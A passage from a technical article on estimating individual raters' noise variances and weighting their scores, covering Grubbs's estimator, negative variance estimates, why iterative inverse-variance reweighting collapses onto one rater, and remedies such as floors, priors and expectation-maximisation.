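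$$\hat\sigma_i^2 = \frac{I}{I-2}\Big(v_i - \frac{1}{I(I-1)}\sum_k v_k\Big)$$

The panel's residual variances are 1.89, 2.89 and 4.56. They sum to 9.33, and a sixth of that is 1.56. Subtracting 1.56 from each residual variance leaves 0.33, 1.33 and 3, and multiplying these by three recovers the raters' variances of 1, 4 and 9.

This estimate has a long history in other fields. In 1948 the statistician Frank Grubbs presented a method for separating the errors of measuring instruments from real variation in the things they measured. *Estimation of Precision of Measurement and Product Variability* (O'Bryon, 1977), a US Army ballistics report, restates the method and explains why it suits destructive tests. Such a test can't be repeated on the same object, but several instruments can record it at once.

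Grubbs's idea is easiest to see with differences between pairs. Subtracting rater 2's scores from rater 1's removes the item values, and the variance of what remains, $V_{12}$, is $\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2$ if the errors are independent. In the panel, $V_{12}=5$, $V_{13}=10$ and $V_{23}=13$. Rater 1's variance appears in the first two and not in the third, so

$$\sigma_1^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(V_{12}+V_{13}-V_{23}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(5+10-13) = 1$$

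With more raters, the estimate for rater 1 combines all the pairs:

$$\hat\sigma_1^2 = \frac{1}{I-1}\Big(\sum_{k\neq 1} V_{1k} - \frac{1}{I-2}\sum_{\substack{k<l\\ k,l\neq 1}} V_{kl}\Big)$$

Crop scientists measure how unpredictably a variety yields from place to place using a variance that Shukla introduced in 1972. It is the corrected residual variance above, with varieties as the raters and growing sites as the items. Piepho (1994), in *Missing observations in the analysis of stability*, notes that it is identical to Grubbs's estimate, so correcting the residuals and comparing the pairs give the same numbers. Physicists call the three-instrument version of this estimate the three-cornered hat. Gray and Allan introduced it in 1974 to measure the stability of oscillators, and Vogel and Ménard (2023), in *How far can the statistical error estimation problem be closed*, trace it back to Grubbs.

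### Negative variances

The correction subtracts one noisy quantity from another, so it can produce a negative variance, which is impossible. For Ana, Ben and Cleo's three clips, dividing each rater's sum of squared residuals by two gives residual variances of 3, 0 and 3. The correction changes these to 6 for Ana, −3 for Ben and 6 for Cleo.

O'Bryon attributes negative estimates to small samples, recording errors and outlying observations. The report's computer program stores the negative values so that it can average them with estimates from later batches, but reports the standard deviation as zero. Storing them is sensible for anyone who sees the same raters in several sessions, since changing them to zero before averaging would raise the average. Neither a negative variance nor a variance of zero can be used to calculate a weight, so the analyst has to set a floor or pull the estimates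 towards a common value.

Three clips are an extreme case, but the problem persists in much larger tables. If the standard panel rates 50 items with normal errors, Rater 1's corrected variance has a standard deviation of 1.02 around its true value of 1, and it is negative about 16% of the time. With 200 items, it is still negative 2% of the time. The uncorrected residual variance is too high, at 1.89 on average, but its standard deviation with 50 items is only 0.38. The most precise rater's variance is the hardest to estimate because the other two raters' larger errors dominate that rater's residuals.

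In this panel, a negative estimate for rater 1 does little harm, because giving rater 1 all the weight produces a variance of 1.00, about the same as the uncorrected weights do. The harm is greater when the raters are equally good and one gets a tiny estimate by luck. With ten items and three equally noisy raters, one of the estimates will be negative about 18% of the time, and giving that rater all the weight would triple the variance of the combined score.

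*Three-Cornered Hat and Groslambert Covariance* (2018), a study of the method's confidence intervals, finds the method reliable from five equivalent degrees of freedom upwards. For a complete table of ratings, that corresponds to six items. This is too few for setting weights, because a weight has to be a single number, while a confidence interval can allow for a very uncertain variance. With six items and three equally noisy raters, one of the three variance estimates would be negative more than a third of the time.

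### Two raters, and tables with gaps

With only two raters, the correction divides by zero. After the biases are removed, the average lies halfway between the two scores, so the residuals are equal and opposite and don't show which rater is noisier. For two instruments, Grubbs used a separate estimate based on the scores themselves. The variance of rater 1's scores across items is the variance of the true item values plus $\sigma_1^2$, and the covariance between the two raters' scores is the variance of the true item values alone. Subtracting the covariance from rater 1's variance leaves $\sigma_1^2$.

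O'Bryon warns that this estimate is precise only if the items are similar or numerous. If the true item values have a variance of 100, and raters 1 and 2 score 50 items, the estimate of rater 1's error variance has a standard deviation of about 3.2, when the true value is 1. A rater who uses the whole scale will also have a larger variance across items than a cautious colleague who stays near the middle, and the formula counts the difference as noise. This weakness matters more for people than for instruments.

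Comparing raters in pairs is convenient when ratings are missing, because it needs only the items that both raters scored. Piepho requires at least two shared items before calculating a pair's variance. There must be at least as many such pairs as raters, and every rater must belong to at least one. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose four raters form a ring in which 1 overlaps with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 1. This gives four pairs and four unknown variances, but adding one to the variances of raters 1 and 3 and subtracting one from those of raters 2 and 4 leaves the sum for every pair unchanged. If three of the raters all overlapped with each other, the variances would be uniquely determined.

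Piepho also describes a more general method that uses the residuals. Each residual is a known combination of all the errors, so its expected square is a known combination of the noise variances, and the analyst can solve for these variances jointly. Analysts who would rather not program this can use *merror*, a package for the statistical language R that requires at least three raters. It includes a maximum likelihood version that accepts missing values, and Grubbs's estimates for complete data.

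All these estimates assume that the raters' errors are independent, which Vogel and Ménard call the most critical assumption of the three-cornered hat. If raters 1 and 2 make some of the same mistakes, with a covariance of $c$, then $V_{12}$ falls by $2c$. Their estimated variances each fall by $c$ and rater 3's rises by $c$, so the pair gets more weight because they share mistakes. Larger panels can partly correct this. With $I$ raters there are $I(I-1)/2$ pairs but only $I$ variances to estimate, and Vogel and Ménard show that the extra information can be used to estimate some of the error covariances. With five raters, five of the ten covariances can be estimated if the analyst assumes values for the other five.

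### Leave-one-out residuals

In a complete table, the weights stay the same if we compare each rater with the average of the other raters instead of the full average, which the rater helps to set. A rater's distance from the others' average is always $I/(I-1)$ times their distance from the full average, so every squared distance grows by the same factor. For the panel, that factor is 9/4, and the three raters' average squared distances become 4.25, 6.5 and 10.25.

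These numbers are easier to interpret. The 4.25 is rater 1's own variance of 1 plus the variance of the average of the other two, which is (4 + 9)/4 = 3.25. Leaving a rater out of the average stops their own errors from being understated, but the average still contains the other raters' noise. That noise is small enough to ignore when there are many other raters, but when there are few, the analyst has to subtract it, which again gives Grubbs's estimate.

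O'Bryon's report describes a related procedure for judging an unfamiliar instrument against the average of two trusted ones. It first checks that the trusted pair are equally precise by testing whether the sums and differences of their scores are correlated. The covariance between the sum and the difference of two scores is $\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2$, so the correlation is zero if the two instruments are equally noisy. A panel with a few proven experts could screen new raters in the same way.

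Leave-one-out residuals change the weights when some items have few raters. For equally noisy raters, the expected squared residual is $\sigma^2$ times $1+1/(m-1)$, which is $2\sigma^2$ on an item with two raters and about $1.1\sigma^2$ on an item with ten. Leave-one-out residuals therefore overstate the noise of people who rate items with few raters, whereas ordinary residuals understate it. Overstating it is safer because it gives less weight to the people about whom there is least evidence.

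### Repeated ratings of the same item

If a rater scores the same item twice, we can estimate their variance without comparing them with anyone else. When the two ratings have independent errors with variance $\sigma_i^2$, half their squared difference has an expected value of $\sigma_i^2$. The item's value and the rater's bias cancel in the difference, so the estimate needs no correction for a small panel, and it cannot be negative.

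Repeats miss part of the noise, though, because a stable preference, such as a dislike of football, shifts both ratings equally. If a rater's inconsistency has a variance of 0.2 and their stable preferences add a variance of 1, their total noise variance is 1.2. An analyst who relied on repeats would estimate it as 0.2 and give the rater six times too much weight relative to a rater without such preferences.

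Janowski and Pinson had 28 people unknowingly rate some clips three or six times, then compared the errors calculated from each person's repeats with those calculated from the additive model. The two distributions of errors covered a similar range but differed statistically. The researchers had expected a difference, because only the model's errors include a person's reactions to particular clips.

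Repeats also take up viewing time. In simulations, Janowski and Pinson tried to estimate a noise level for each rater and one for each clip. They got reasonable precision with 25 people and 25 clips when each person rated every clip six times, but needed about 180 people and 180 clips when each person rated every clip once. Estimating only the raters' noise levels takes fewer people, as long as there are many clips. They advise against judging a person on a handful of repeats, because occasional large slips are normal.

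Repeated ratings also improve the item averages. Janowski and Pinson compared averages from smaller groups with the averages from all 28 people. Eighteen people rating once achieved a squared correlation of 0.984, and six different people rating three times achieved 0.966 from the same number of ratings. Adding a seventh person raised the latter figure to 0.983. All three figures are inflated because the overall averages include the smaller groups' own ratings. This suggests that 21 ratings with repeats give averages about as accurate as 18 without, so measuring each person's consistency takes only a few extra ratings.

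### The rater's own stated uncertainty

Raters can also report how sure they are. Of these approaches, only this one gives a separate variance for each rating without repeat ratings, so it can distinguish a person's confident judgements from their guesses. Two blog posts on valuing research show how it might work.

Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, asked six researchers from the effective altruism movement to compare 15 documents, from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Each spent one or two hours estimating how many times as valuable one document was as another. The estimates were often inconsistent. One researcher's three successive comparisons implied that one document was 400 times as valuable as another, but the same researcher put the ratio at 33 when comparing the two directly.

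Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, reanalysed the answers with least squares. Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences, so the answer for documents $a$ and $b$ becomes

$$\log(\text{ratio}) = \beta_a - \beta_b + \text{noise}$$

where $\beta_a$ is the logarithm of document $a$'s value to that researcher. Moss fitted each researcher separately and used the standard deviation of the residuals as a measure of inconsistency. Degrees of freedom matter here, because each fit estimates 14 values from fewer than 40 comparisons. Dividing by the number of comparisons would have understated the variance by more than a third.

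Five of the six researchers had residual standard deviations between 0.86 and 1.04, so their answers were typically off by a factor of two to three. The sixth, Gavin Leech, had a residual standard deviation of 2.22, which corresponds to a factor of about nine. Inverse-variance weights would have given Leech less than a sixth of the weight of a researcher whose standard deviation was 0.87. But removing four of Leech's comparisons lowered Leech's standard deviation to 0.87, and Sempere had described Leech as generally consistent and trying to be so. Squaring the residuals lets a few outlying answers determine a rater's weight, and Moss recommends robust regression, which limits their influence.

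Like repeated ratings, these residuals measure each rater's self-consistency. Fin Moorhouse's residual standard deviation was an unremarkable 1.04, but Moorhouse agreed with the other five researchers less (0.40 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement) than they agreed with each other (0.60 to 0.91). Weights based on self-consistency would hardly have reduced Moorhouse's influence. Whether they should have depends on whether Moorhouse was mistaken or saw something the others missed, and we can't tell which from the residuals or the agreement scores.

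Sempere's researchers gave single numbers. Sempere later changed the app to accept ranges and probability distributions, and Moss proposes weighted least squares for such answers. The analyst takes the mean and standard deviation of each stated distribution on the logarithmic scale, uses the mean as the answer, and bases the weight on the standard deviation. Moss writes the weight as one over the standard deviation, but it should be one over its square. Someone who says "ten times as valuable, give or take a factor of four" has twice the logarithmic standard deviation of someone who says "give or take a factor of two", and should get a quarter of the weight.

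Moss doubts that asking for distributions is worth the trouble, since the pattern of a person's comparisons already shows which documents they find hard to value. Overconfidence is another objection. Moss's model includes a multiplier to allow for stated uncertainties being too small by the same factor, and a shared factor doesn't affect the weights. But if only one rater states half their true uncertainty, that rater gets four times the weight they should. With enough data, an analyst could estimate a separate multiplier for each rater by dividing the rater's residuals by their stated standard deviations and averaging the squares. The residuals would then determine each rater's overall weight, and the stated uncertainties would only determine how to divide it among that rater's answers.

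## Repeating the reweighting without settling on one rater

The two-stage estimate calculates residuals from plain averages and stops after one weighted fit. The item values from that fit are usually more accurate than the plain averages, so residuals calculated from them are closer to the raters' true errors and give better variance estimates and weights. Iterative reweighting recalculates the residuals, variances and weights after each fit, then fits again, until the item values and variances barely change.

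Extra rounds help most when bad ratings distort the starting averages. De Kerchove and Van Dooren (2007), in *Iterative Filtering for a Dynamical Reputation System*, added 237 simulated raters who scored films at random to a set of 100,000 film ratings from 943 people. One round of reweighting barely separated the random raters from the real ones, but repeating it until convergence separated them much more clearly. In total, the random raters shifted the films' weighted scores 30% less than the plain averages.

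These weights were not inverse variances. With inverse-variance weights, the rounds can continue past the best weights until one rater has all the weight.

### The alternating algorithm

Li and colleagues published the best-known version of iterative reweighting for ratings:

1. Set each item value to the item's mean rating, and each bias to the average gap between the rater's scores and those means.
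2. Subtract the item value and the bias from every rating to get the residuals.
3. Set each rater's $\hat\sigma_i$ to the standard deviation of that rater's residuals.
4. Recalculate each item value as a weighted mean, using the biases from the previous round:
$$\hat\theta_j = \frac{\sum_i (y_{ij}-\hat b_i)/\hat\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\hat\sigma_i^2}$$
5. Recalculate each bias as the average gap between the rater's scores and the new item values.
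6. Square the changes in the item values, add them up and take the square root. Stop if the result is below $10^{-8}$, and otherwise return to step 2.

Missing ratings drop out of the sums. Steps 3, 4 and 5 each maximise the same quantity, the log-likelihood of the ratings under normal errors, over one group of unknowns while holding the others fixed:

$$L = \sum_{i,j}\Big[-\log\sigma_i - \frac{(y_{ij}-\theta_j-b_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\Big]$$

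An older standard procedure for video tests performs only step 1 and then averages the bias-corrected ratings with equal weights. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) later adopted the full algorithm in Recommendation P.913 (ITU, 2021), in a clause on improving data quality under challenging test conditions. According to *ZREC*, by Zhu, Ak and colleagues, the algorithm also appears in an annex to the 2022 edition of P.910. The October 2023 edition, ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023), includes it in a clause of the main text, with reference code in an appendix, and calls the result a "bias-subtracted consistency-weighted" mean opinion score. The July 2026 edition has since replaced the 2023 one.

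### Starting with gentler weights

In *Decoding Information from noisy, redundant, and intentionally-distorted sources* (2006), the physicists Yu, Zhang and colleagues had proposed a similar scheme for websites where users rate things. They start from equal weights, then make each rater's weight proportional to $1/v_i^{\beta}$, where $v_i$ is the rater's average squared residual. For numerical stability, they begin with $\beta = 1/2$, which corresponds to weights of $1/\sigma_i$. They then move towards $\beta = 1$, or $1/\sigma_i^2$, as the rounds proceed.

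The start is stable. Suppose one of $I$ raters already has almost all the weight, and there are enough items to measure every residual variance exactly. With $\beta = 1/2$, each further round multiplies the other raters' small share by at least $\sqrt{I-1}$, so with three or more raters the weights move back towards the group. For the standard panel, whose noise variances are 1, 4 and 9, the weights settle at about 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19. The combined estimate then has a variance of 0.97, compared with 1.56 for the plain average and a minimum of 0.73.

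Staying at $\beta = 1/2$ gives up part of the possible gain. In *Information filtering via Iterative Refinement*, Laureti, Moret and colleagues simulated 100 raters whose noise standard deviations ranged from 1 to 5, and found that $\beta = 1$ almost always did better than $\beta = 1/2$. But once $\beta$ reaches 1, the remaining rounds match those of the alternating algorithm except in how they treat bias, and having started with a smaller $\beta$ no longer protects against collapse.

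### How the panel collapses

The table uses the standard panel again, without the biases and with unlimited items, so the results don't depend on chance. Each row shows the weights after a given number of rounds, the variance of the combined estimate, and rater 1's residual variance, which sets rater 1's next weight.

| Rounds of reweighting | Weights of raters 1, 2 and 3 | Variance of the combined estimate | Rater 1's residual variance |
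|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.556 | 1.89 |
| 1 | 0.48, 0.32, 0.20 | 0.995 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.63, 0.26, 0.10 | 0.775 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.751 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.94, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.896 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.996, 0.003, 0.001 | 0.992 | 0.00007 |

The first three rounds bring the variance of the estimate close to its minimum of 0.735. The weights pass their best values, 0.73, 0.18 and 0.08, between the second and third rounds. After that the variance rises until it reaches 1, when the estimate is just rater 1's rating.

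The cause is again the pull that each rater exerts on the combined score. With independent errors and a weight of $u_i$ for rater $i$, the expected squared residual is

$$E[r_{ij}^2] = \sigma_i^2(1-2u_i) + \sum_k u_k^2\sigma_k^2$$

Laureti and colleagues use this formula in their analysis. A larger weight pulls the combined score towards the rater's own scores, which shrinks the rater's residuals and so increases the weight again.

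Repeated reweighting moves toward rater 1 even when it starts from the best weights. At those weights, $u_i\sigma_i^2$ equals the minimum variance for every rater, so each expected squared residual is $\sigma_i^2$ minus that minimum. For the panel, the minimum is 0.73 and the expected squared residuals are about 0.27, 3.27 and 8.27. The subtraction removes nearly three quarters of rater 1's variance but only 8% of rater 3's. The next round would therefore raise rater 1's weight from 0.73 to 0.90 and the variance of the estimate from 0.73 to 0.84.

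### A likelihood with no maximum

The log-likelihood $L$ has no maximum, so a better numerical method wouldn't help. If every item value equals rater 1's rating minus rater 1's bias, rater 1's residuals are all zero. The squared term for rater 1 then disappears, and $-\log\sigma_1$ grows without limit as $\sigma_1$ approaches zero, while the other raters' terms stay finite. The same holds for any rater, so the likelihood has one infinite peak per rater.

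After step 3, $L$ depends only on the product of the raters' residual variances, and a smaller product means a higher likelihood. Over the table's first five rows, the product falls from 24.9 to 16.2, 10.7, 4.9 and 0.56. The best weights give a product of 7.2, so maximising the likelihood moves the weights away from the best ones.

The peak the algorithm reaches depends on its starting weights. If rater 3 starts with 90% of the weight and the others with 5% each, rater 3 ends up with all of it, and the combined estimate has a variance of 9, nearly six times that of the plain average. For Ana, Ben and Cleo's three clips, the algorithm fails in the first round because Ben's residuals are all zero, so step 4 divides by zero.

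Yu and colleagues argue that misleading local solutions rarely occur in their problem, and several of their simulations used 400 raters. But de Kerchove and Van Dooren say that the inverse-variance scheme is sensitive to its starting point, may have several solutions and is not guaranteed to converge. The three-rater panel supports their view, though a panel of 400 is much less vulnerable to these problems.

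### Why large panels are safer

Suppose $I$ raters are equally noisy, and one has slightly more weight than the rest. Putting the formula for the residual variance through one round of reweighting multiplies the excess by about

$$\frac{2}{I-1}$$

After one round, less than 9% of the excess remains with 24 raters, half remains with five, and all of it remains with three.

The infinite peaks still exist in a large panel, but the algorithm reaches one only if it starts close to it. In a panel of $I$ raters, if the other raters share the remaining weight equally, one rater's weight grows to 100% only if it starts above $1-2/I$. This threshold is 92% in a panel of 24, 60% in a panel of five, and one third in a panel of three, which is the equal weight each rater starts with.

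Even in a large panel, one exceptionally precise rater can make the weights collapse onto that rater. When the others are equally noisy, the same formula shows that iteration starting from equal weights must collapse if the precise rater's correct weight is above roughly a quarter (a third in a panel of three). Suppose 23 raters have a noise variance of 1 and one has a variance of 0.1, which makes the precise rater's correct weight 0.30. The plain average has a variance of 0.040 and the best weighted mean 0.030, but iterating to convergence gives 0.10 because it discards 23 useful raters. That is worse than the plain average, whereas the collapse in the three-rater panel still ends with a lower variance than the plain average.

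Ordinary laboratory panels are well inside the safe region. In a panel of 24 raters from the typical distribution described earlier, a rater with a noise standard deviation of 0.45, near the precise end of the range, should get about 8% of the weight.

### Stopping after one or two rounds

The easiest remedy is to stop early. In the three-rater panel, two rounds reduce the variance to 0.775, within 6% of the minimum. In the 24-rater panel with one exceptional rater, two rounds reduce it to 0.0305, within 1% of the minimum.

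Zhu and colleagues estimate bias and noise without iterating. They standardise each score by its item's mean and standard deviation, then use the mean of each rater's standardised scores as the rater's bias and the standard deviation of those scores as the noise level. On panels of 26 and 20 people, these noise levels correlated at 0.94 and 0.96 with those from the iterated algorithm. The true noise levels in both panels are unknown, so the correlations show only that the two methods give similar answers when there are 20 or more raters.

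The drawback of stopping early is that the number of rounds is arbitrary. When a large share of the ratings are random, as in the film data, the first round starts from badly distorted averages, so more rounds are worth running.

### Floors and priors

An analyst can instead forbid small variances. Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Inference for Learning from Untrusted Sources*, replace any estimated variance below a floor $\epsilon$ with $\epsilon$ itself in every round. A floor guarantees that no weight becomes infinite, but its size determines how accurate the result is. For the three-rater panel, iterating to convergence gives:

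| Floor | Rater 1's weight | Variance of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.997 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 1.10 |

A tiny variance floor, added to avoid dividing by zero, does almost nothing to prevent the collapse. A useful floor has to be near the most precise rater's true variance, which the analyst doesn't know. A floor that is too high gives precise and mediocre raters the same weight, as a floor of 2 does with raters 1 and 2.

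A prior is a softer version of the same idea. It is a probability distribution that describes which variances are plausible before anyone looks at the ratings, and it shrinks each estimate towards a typical value. The usual choice is the inverted gamma distribution. In effect, it gives each rater $\nu$ imaginary ratings with an average squared error of $s^2$, so that a rater with $J$ real ratings has an estimated variance of

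$$\tilde\sigma_i^2 = \frac{J v_i + \nu s^2}{J+\nu}$$

When everyone has rated the same number of items, the resulting weights are proportional to $1/(v_i + \nu s^2/J)$. The prior adds a constant to every residual variance, and that constant shrinks as the number of items grows. If $s^2 = 4$ and $\nu = 10$, the constant is 0.8 with 50 items, and iterating on the three-rater panel's expected residual variances gives a combined variance of about 0.74. With 1,000 items, the constant is 0.04 and the combined variance is 0.98. More data weakens this remedy because the pull on the combined score doesn't shrink along with the constant. An analyst with few raters and many items would need to strengthen the prior in proportion to the number of items.

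Some priors don't prevent a rater's estimated variance from going to zero. Variance estimates can also fall to zero or below in factor analysis, which explains many measurements through a few hidden quantities. This is called the Heywood problem. *Sparse Bayesian factor analysis when the number of factors is unknown* (2023) warns that the common prior proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$ doesn't prevent it, because the posterior, which combines the prior with the data, can still have a peak at zero.

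de Kerchove and Van Dooren change the weights themselves to $c - v_i$, where $c$ is a constant large enough to keep every weight from going negative. They prove that the iteration then converges to a single solution from any start. The price is that these are no longer the best weights. With $c = 10$ and the panel's true variances in place of $v_i$, the weights would be 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06, and the variance 0.91 instead of 0.73. A large $c$ leads back to the plain average. They also mention weights of $1/(c+v_i)$, which add a constant to the variance, as the prior does. The remaining remedy is to calculate the right constant from the data.

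### Adding the uncertainty back

The alternating algorithm measures each rater's errors from the estimated item values as if those were exact. Expectation–maximisation, a general method for fitting models with unobserved quantities, treats the item values as random and allows for the uncertainty that remains about each one. If true item values have a variance of $\tau^2$ around a common mean, then the uncertainty about item $j$, given its ratings and the current noise variances, is

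$$\lambda_j = \Big(\frac{1}{\tau^2} + \sum_i\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\Big)^{-1}$$

where the sum covers the people who rated the item. The expectation step calculates $\lambda_j$ and the most probable item value. The maximisation step then sets

$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{J_i}\sum_j\big(r_{ij}^2+\lambda_j\big)$$

where $J_i$ is the number of items that rater $i$ scored. Nguyen and colleagues use these updates, and re-estimate $\tau^2$ in each round as well. The only change from the alternating algorithm's variance step is the added $\lambda_j$. It keeps a rater's estimated variance above zero even if all of that rater's residuals are zero.

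The true variances are a fixed point of this procedure, so an analyst who starts from them stays there. When the items differ widely, $1/\tau^2$ is negligible and $\lambda_j$ equals $1/\sum_i(1/\sigma_i^2)$, the minimum variance of the weighted mean. The true variances give the weights that achieve this minimum, and each rater's expected squared residual is then $\sigma_i^2-\lambda_j$. Adding $\lambda_j$ back gives $\sigma_i^2$. For the panel, the sums are 0.27 + 0.73 = 1, 3.27 + 0.73 = 4, and 8.27 + 0.73 = 9. The result also holds when $\tau^2$ is small, because the expected squared residual is still $\sigma_i^2-\lambda_j$, with a smaller $\lambda_j$. The errors must be independent for this check, but they need not be normal.

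The same term removes the distortion from items with few raters. If $m$ equally noisy people rate an item and the items differ widely, $\lambda_j$ is $\sigma^2/m$, which is exactly how far each rater's expected squared residual falls below $\sigma^2$.

Laureti and colleagues derived nearly the same correction in a different way. They calculated how far the residual variance falls below the true variance in a large panel, found a gap of about $1/\sum_i(1/\sigma_i^2)$, and proposed adding it back before setting the weights. In their simulations with 100 raters and many items, the correction made the variance estimates about a hundred times more accurate. *Statistical analysis of factor models of high dimension* (2012) likewise finds, for a wider class of models, that when the number of variables (here, raters) is fixed, variance estimates from residuals stay wrong however many observations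 there are, while its maximum likelihood estimates approach the true values.

Expectation–maximisation has drawbacks too. It can be slow. In the three-rater panel, once the estimates are close to the true variances, each round removes only about 4% of the remaining error, so a tenfold reduction takes about 60 rounds. The item values improve sooner. Starting from the uncorrected residual variances, three rounds reduce the variance of the combined estimate from 0.995 to 0.82. The starting variances should be of a realistic size, because a variance that starts near zero grows very slowly.

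The method also does not remove the chance errors of a short table. With three raters, complete data and no assumption about how widely the items vary, it gives the same weights as Grubbs's small-panel correction whenever all of Grubbs's variance estimates are positive. When Grubbs's estimate for one rater is negative, that rater's estimated variance shrinks to zero and that rater receives all the weight, so small panels also need a variance floor or a prior.

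Nguyen and colleagues compared expectation–maximisation with floored iteration in federated learning, where several parties train one model together without pooling their data. Each party's update to the model corresponds to a rating. With five honest parties and five sending random numbers, floored iteration reached 90% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits, expectation–maximisation 89%, and equal weights 49%. On a text task the figures were 50%, 56% and 16%, in the same order. In a group of ten that includes useless members, weighting at all evidently matters much more than which of the two methods is used.

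### Signs of collapse

The reweighting converges quickly even when it collapses onto one rater, so convergence does not show that the result is sound. In the panel's last two rounds, rater 1's residual variance fell from 0.16 to 0.013 and then to 0.00007. A stopping rule based only on changes in the item values will be met despite the collapse.

A clearer sign is that one rater has much more weight than the rest. When the others are about equally noisy, a weight above a quarter is a reason to compare the result with expectation–maximisation. If switching to expectation–maximisation lowers rater 1's weight from nearly 1 to about 0.73, as it would in the standard panel, the iteration had collapsed.

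An implausibly small variance is another sign that the reweighting has settled on one rater. On a form that accepts only whole numbers, rounding alone adds an error with a variance of about 1/12, or a standard deviation of 0.29 points. The lowest noise standard deviation in Janowski and Pinson's panel of 213 viewers was 0.43. An estimated standard deviation of 0.05 on such a scale almost certainly means that the combined score has become a copy of one person's ratings.

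The analyst can also run the algorithm from several starting points, such as equal weights and then half the weight on each rater in turn. In a sound panel of 24 similar raters, all the runs end at the same item values. Starting with nearly all the weight on one rater would be an unfair test, because the algorithm then collapses onto that rater in any panel.

Simulations by Li and colleagues contain a likely example. They fitted their model to 22 datasets, generated artificial ratings from each fit, and ran the algorithm on those ratings. For 21 of the datasets, it needed between 10 and 20 rounds on average, and its nominal 95% intervals contained the true item value 92% to 94% of the time. For the remaining dataset, MM2 2, it needed 55 rounds, and the intervals contained the true value only 68% of the time. A second solver for the same likelihood, which starts from different values and takes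 smaller steps, raised that figure to 82%, while on the other datasets the two solvers differed by less than two percentage points. The plain average's confidence intervals were also much wider for MM2 2 than for any other dataset, as they would be with few raters. Li and colleagues attribute the usual slight shortfall below 95% to their use of the normal distribution instead of Student's t, but that can't explain why the two solvers disagree. Partial collapse in some of the simulated panels would explain the disagreement, the slow convergence and the overly narrow intervals.

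## When a plain average is the better choice

Inverse-variance weights cannot do worse than equal weights if the analyst knows the variances. That guarantee no longer holds when the variances are estimated, because errors in the estimates carry over into the weights. When raters have similar variances or have rated few items, these errors can reduce accuracy by more than the weighting improves it.

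### The cost of wrong weights

Let $u_i$ be the best weight for rater $i$, and suppose the analyst multiplies it by a factor $g_i$, which is 1 if the weight is right and 2 if it is twice too large. After rescaling the weights to sum to one, the variance of the combined estimate is $\sum_i u_i^2 g_i^2\sigma_i^2$ divided by $(\sum_i u_i g_i)^2$. At the best weights, $u_i\sigma_i^2$ equals the minimum variance for every rater, so

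$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}}{\mathrm{Var}_{\min}} = \frac{\sum_i u_i g_i^2}{\big(\sum_i u_i g_i\big)^2}$$

Multiplying every weight by the same factor doesn't change the weighted average, because the factor cancels. Errors in the weights matter only when they scale some raters' weights more than others. In the standard panel, with noise variances of 1, 4 and 9, doubling rater 3's weight by mistake raises the variance of the weighted average by 6%.

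Moderate errors in the weights raise the variance of the weighted average only slightly. Tukey (1948), in *Approximate Weights*, showed that the largest fractional increase in variance is close to the square of the largest fractional error in any weight, and that the average increase is about half that. Weights that are wrong by up to 20% therefore raise the variance by at most about 4%. Rounding weights to two significant figures raises it by at most a quarter of a percent.

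Rubin and Weisberg (1974), in *The Variance of a Linear Combination of Independent Estimators Using Estimated Weights*, gave an exact version for weights that are themselves random. If the estimated weights $\hat u_i$ are independent of the ratings they combine, the expected ratio is

$$1 + \sum_i \frac{E\big[(\hat u_i-u_i)^2\big]}{u_i}$$

Because of the division by $u_i$, an error of a given size in a rater's weight raises the panel's variance more when the rater deserves little weight. An error of 0.05 adds 0.3% to the variance for rater 1 and 3% for rater 3.

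With estimated variances, the factor is $g_i=\sigma_i^2/\hat\sigma_i^2$. Let $\nu$ be the number of residual degrees of freedom behind each rater's estimate, which is one less than the number of items in a complete table with many raters. If the noise is normal, $\nu\hat\sigma_i^2/\sigma_i^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, and therefore

$$E[g_i] = \frac{\nu}{\nu-2}, \qquad E[g_i^2] = \frac{\nu^2}{(\nu-2)(\nu-4)}$$

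In a large panel, the two sums in the cost formula approach these expected values, so the ratio approaches

$$\frac{E[g_i^2]}{E[g_i]^2} = \frac{\nu-2}{\nu-4} = 1+\frac{2}{\nu-4}$$

Using estimated weights instead of the true ones increases the variance of the combined estimate by 33% when each rater's variance estimate has ten degrees of freedom, 4% with 50 and 2% with 100. Most of the increase comes from raters whose estimated variance is too low by chance. A variance estimate that is half the true value doubles a rater's weight, while one that is 50% too high reduces it by only a third. With four or fewer degrees of freedom, $E[g_i^2]$ is infinite, and the increase keeps getting larger as raters are added.

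Estimating weights adds less variance in small panels, because there are fewer weights to get wrong. For two equally noisy raters, Rubin and Weisberg's formula gives a variance exactly $1+1/(\nu+1)$ times that of the plain average, so with ten degrees of freedom the increase is 9%.

### Where estimated weights break even

The gain from weighting depends on how much the noise variances differ. In the lognormal distribution that Viola and Janowski fitted to 423 laboratory raters, the logarithms of the noise standard deviations have a standard deviation of 0.191. The logarithm of the noise variance is twice as large, so its standard deviation is 0.382. For a lognormal distribution, the mean variance times the mean inverse variance is the exponential of that figure squared:

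$$e^{0.382^2} = e^{4\times 0.191^2} \approx 1.16$$

Equal weights therefore give a variance 16% above the minimum. Estimated weights do equally well when $2/(\nu-4)=0.157$, which happens at about 17 degrees of freedom, or 18 items. This number of items changes quickly with the spread, as the table shows for a typical noise standard deviation of 0.65.

| Spread of the log standard deviations | Range covering 95% of raters | Excess variance with equal weights | Break-even degrees of freedom |
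|---|---|---|---|
| 0.096 (half the laboratory figure) | 0.54 to 0.78 | 4% | 58 |
| 0.191 (laboratory) | 0.45 to 0.95 | 16% | 17 |
| 0.382 (twice the laboratory figure) | 0.31 to 1.37 | 79% | 7 |

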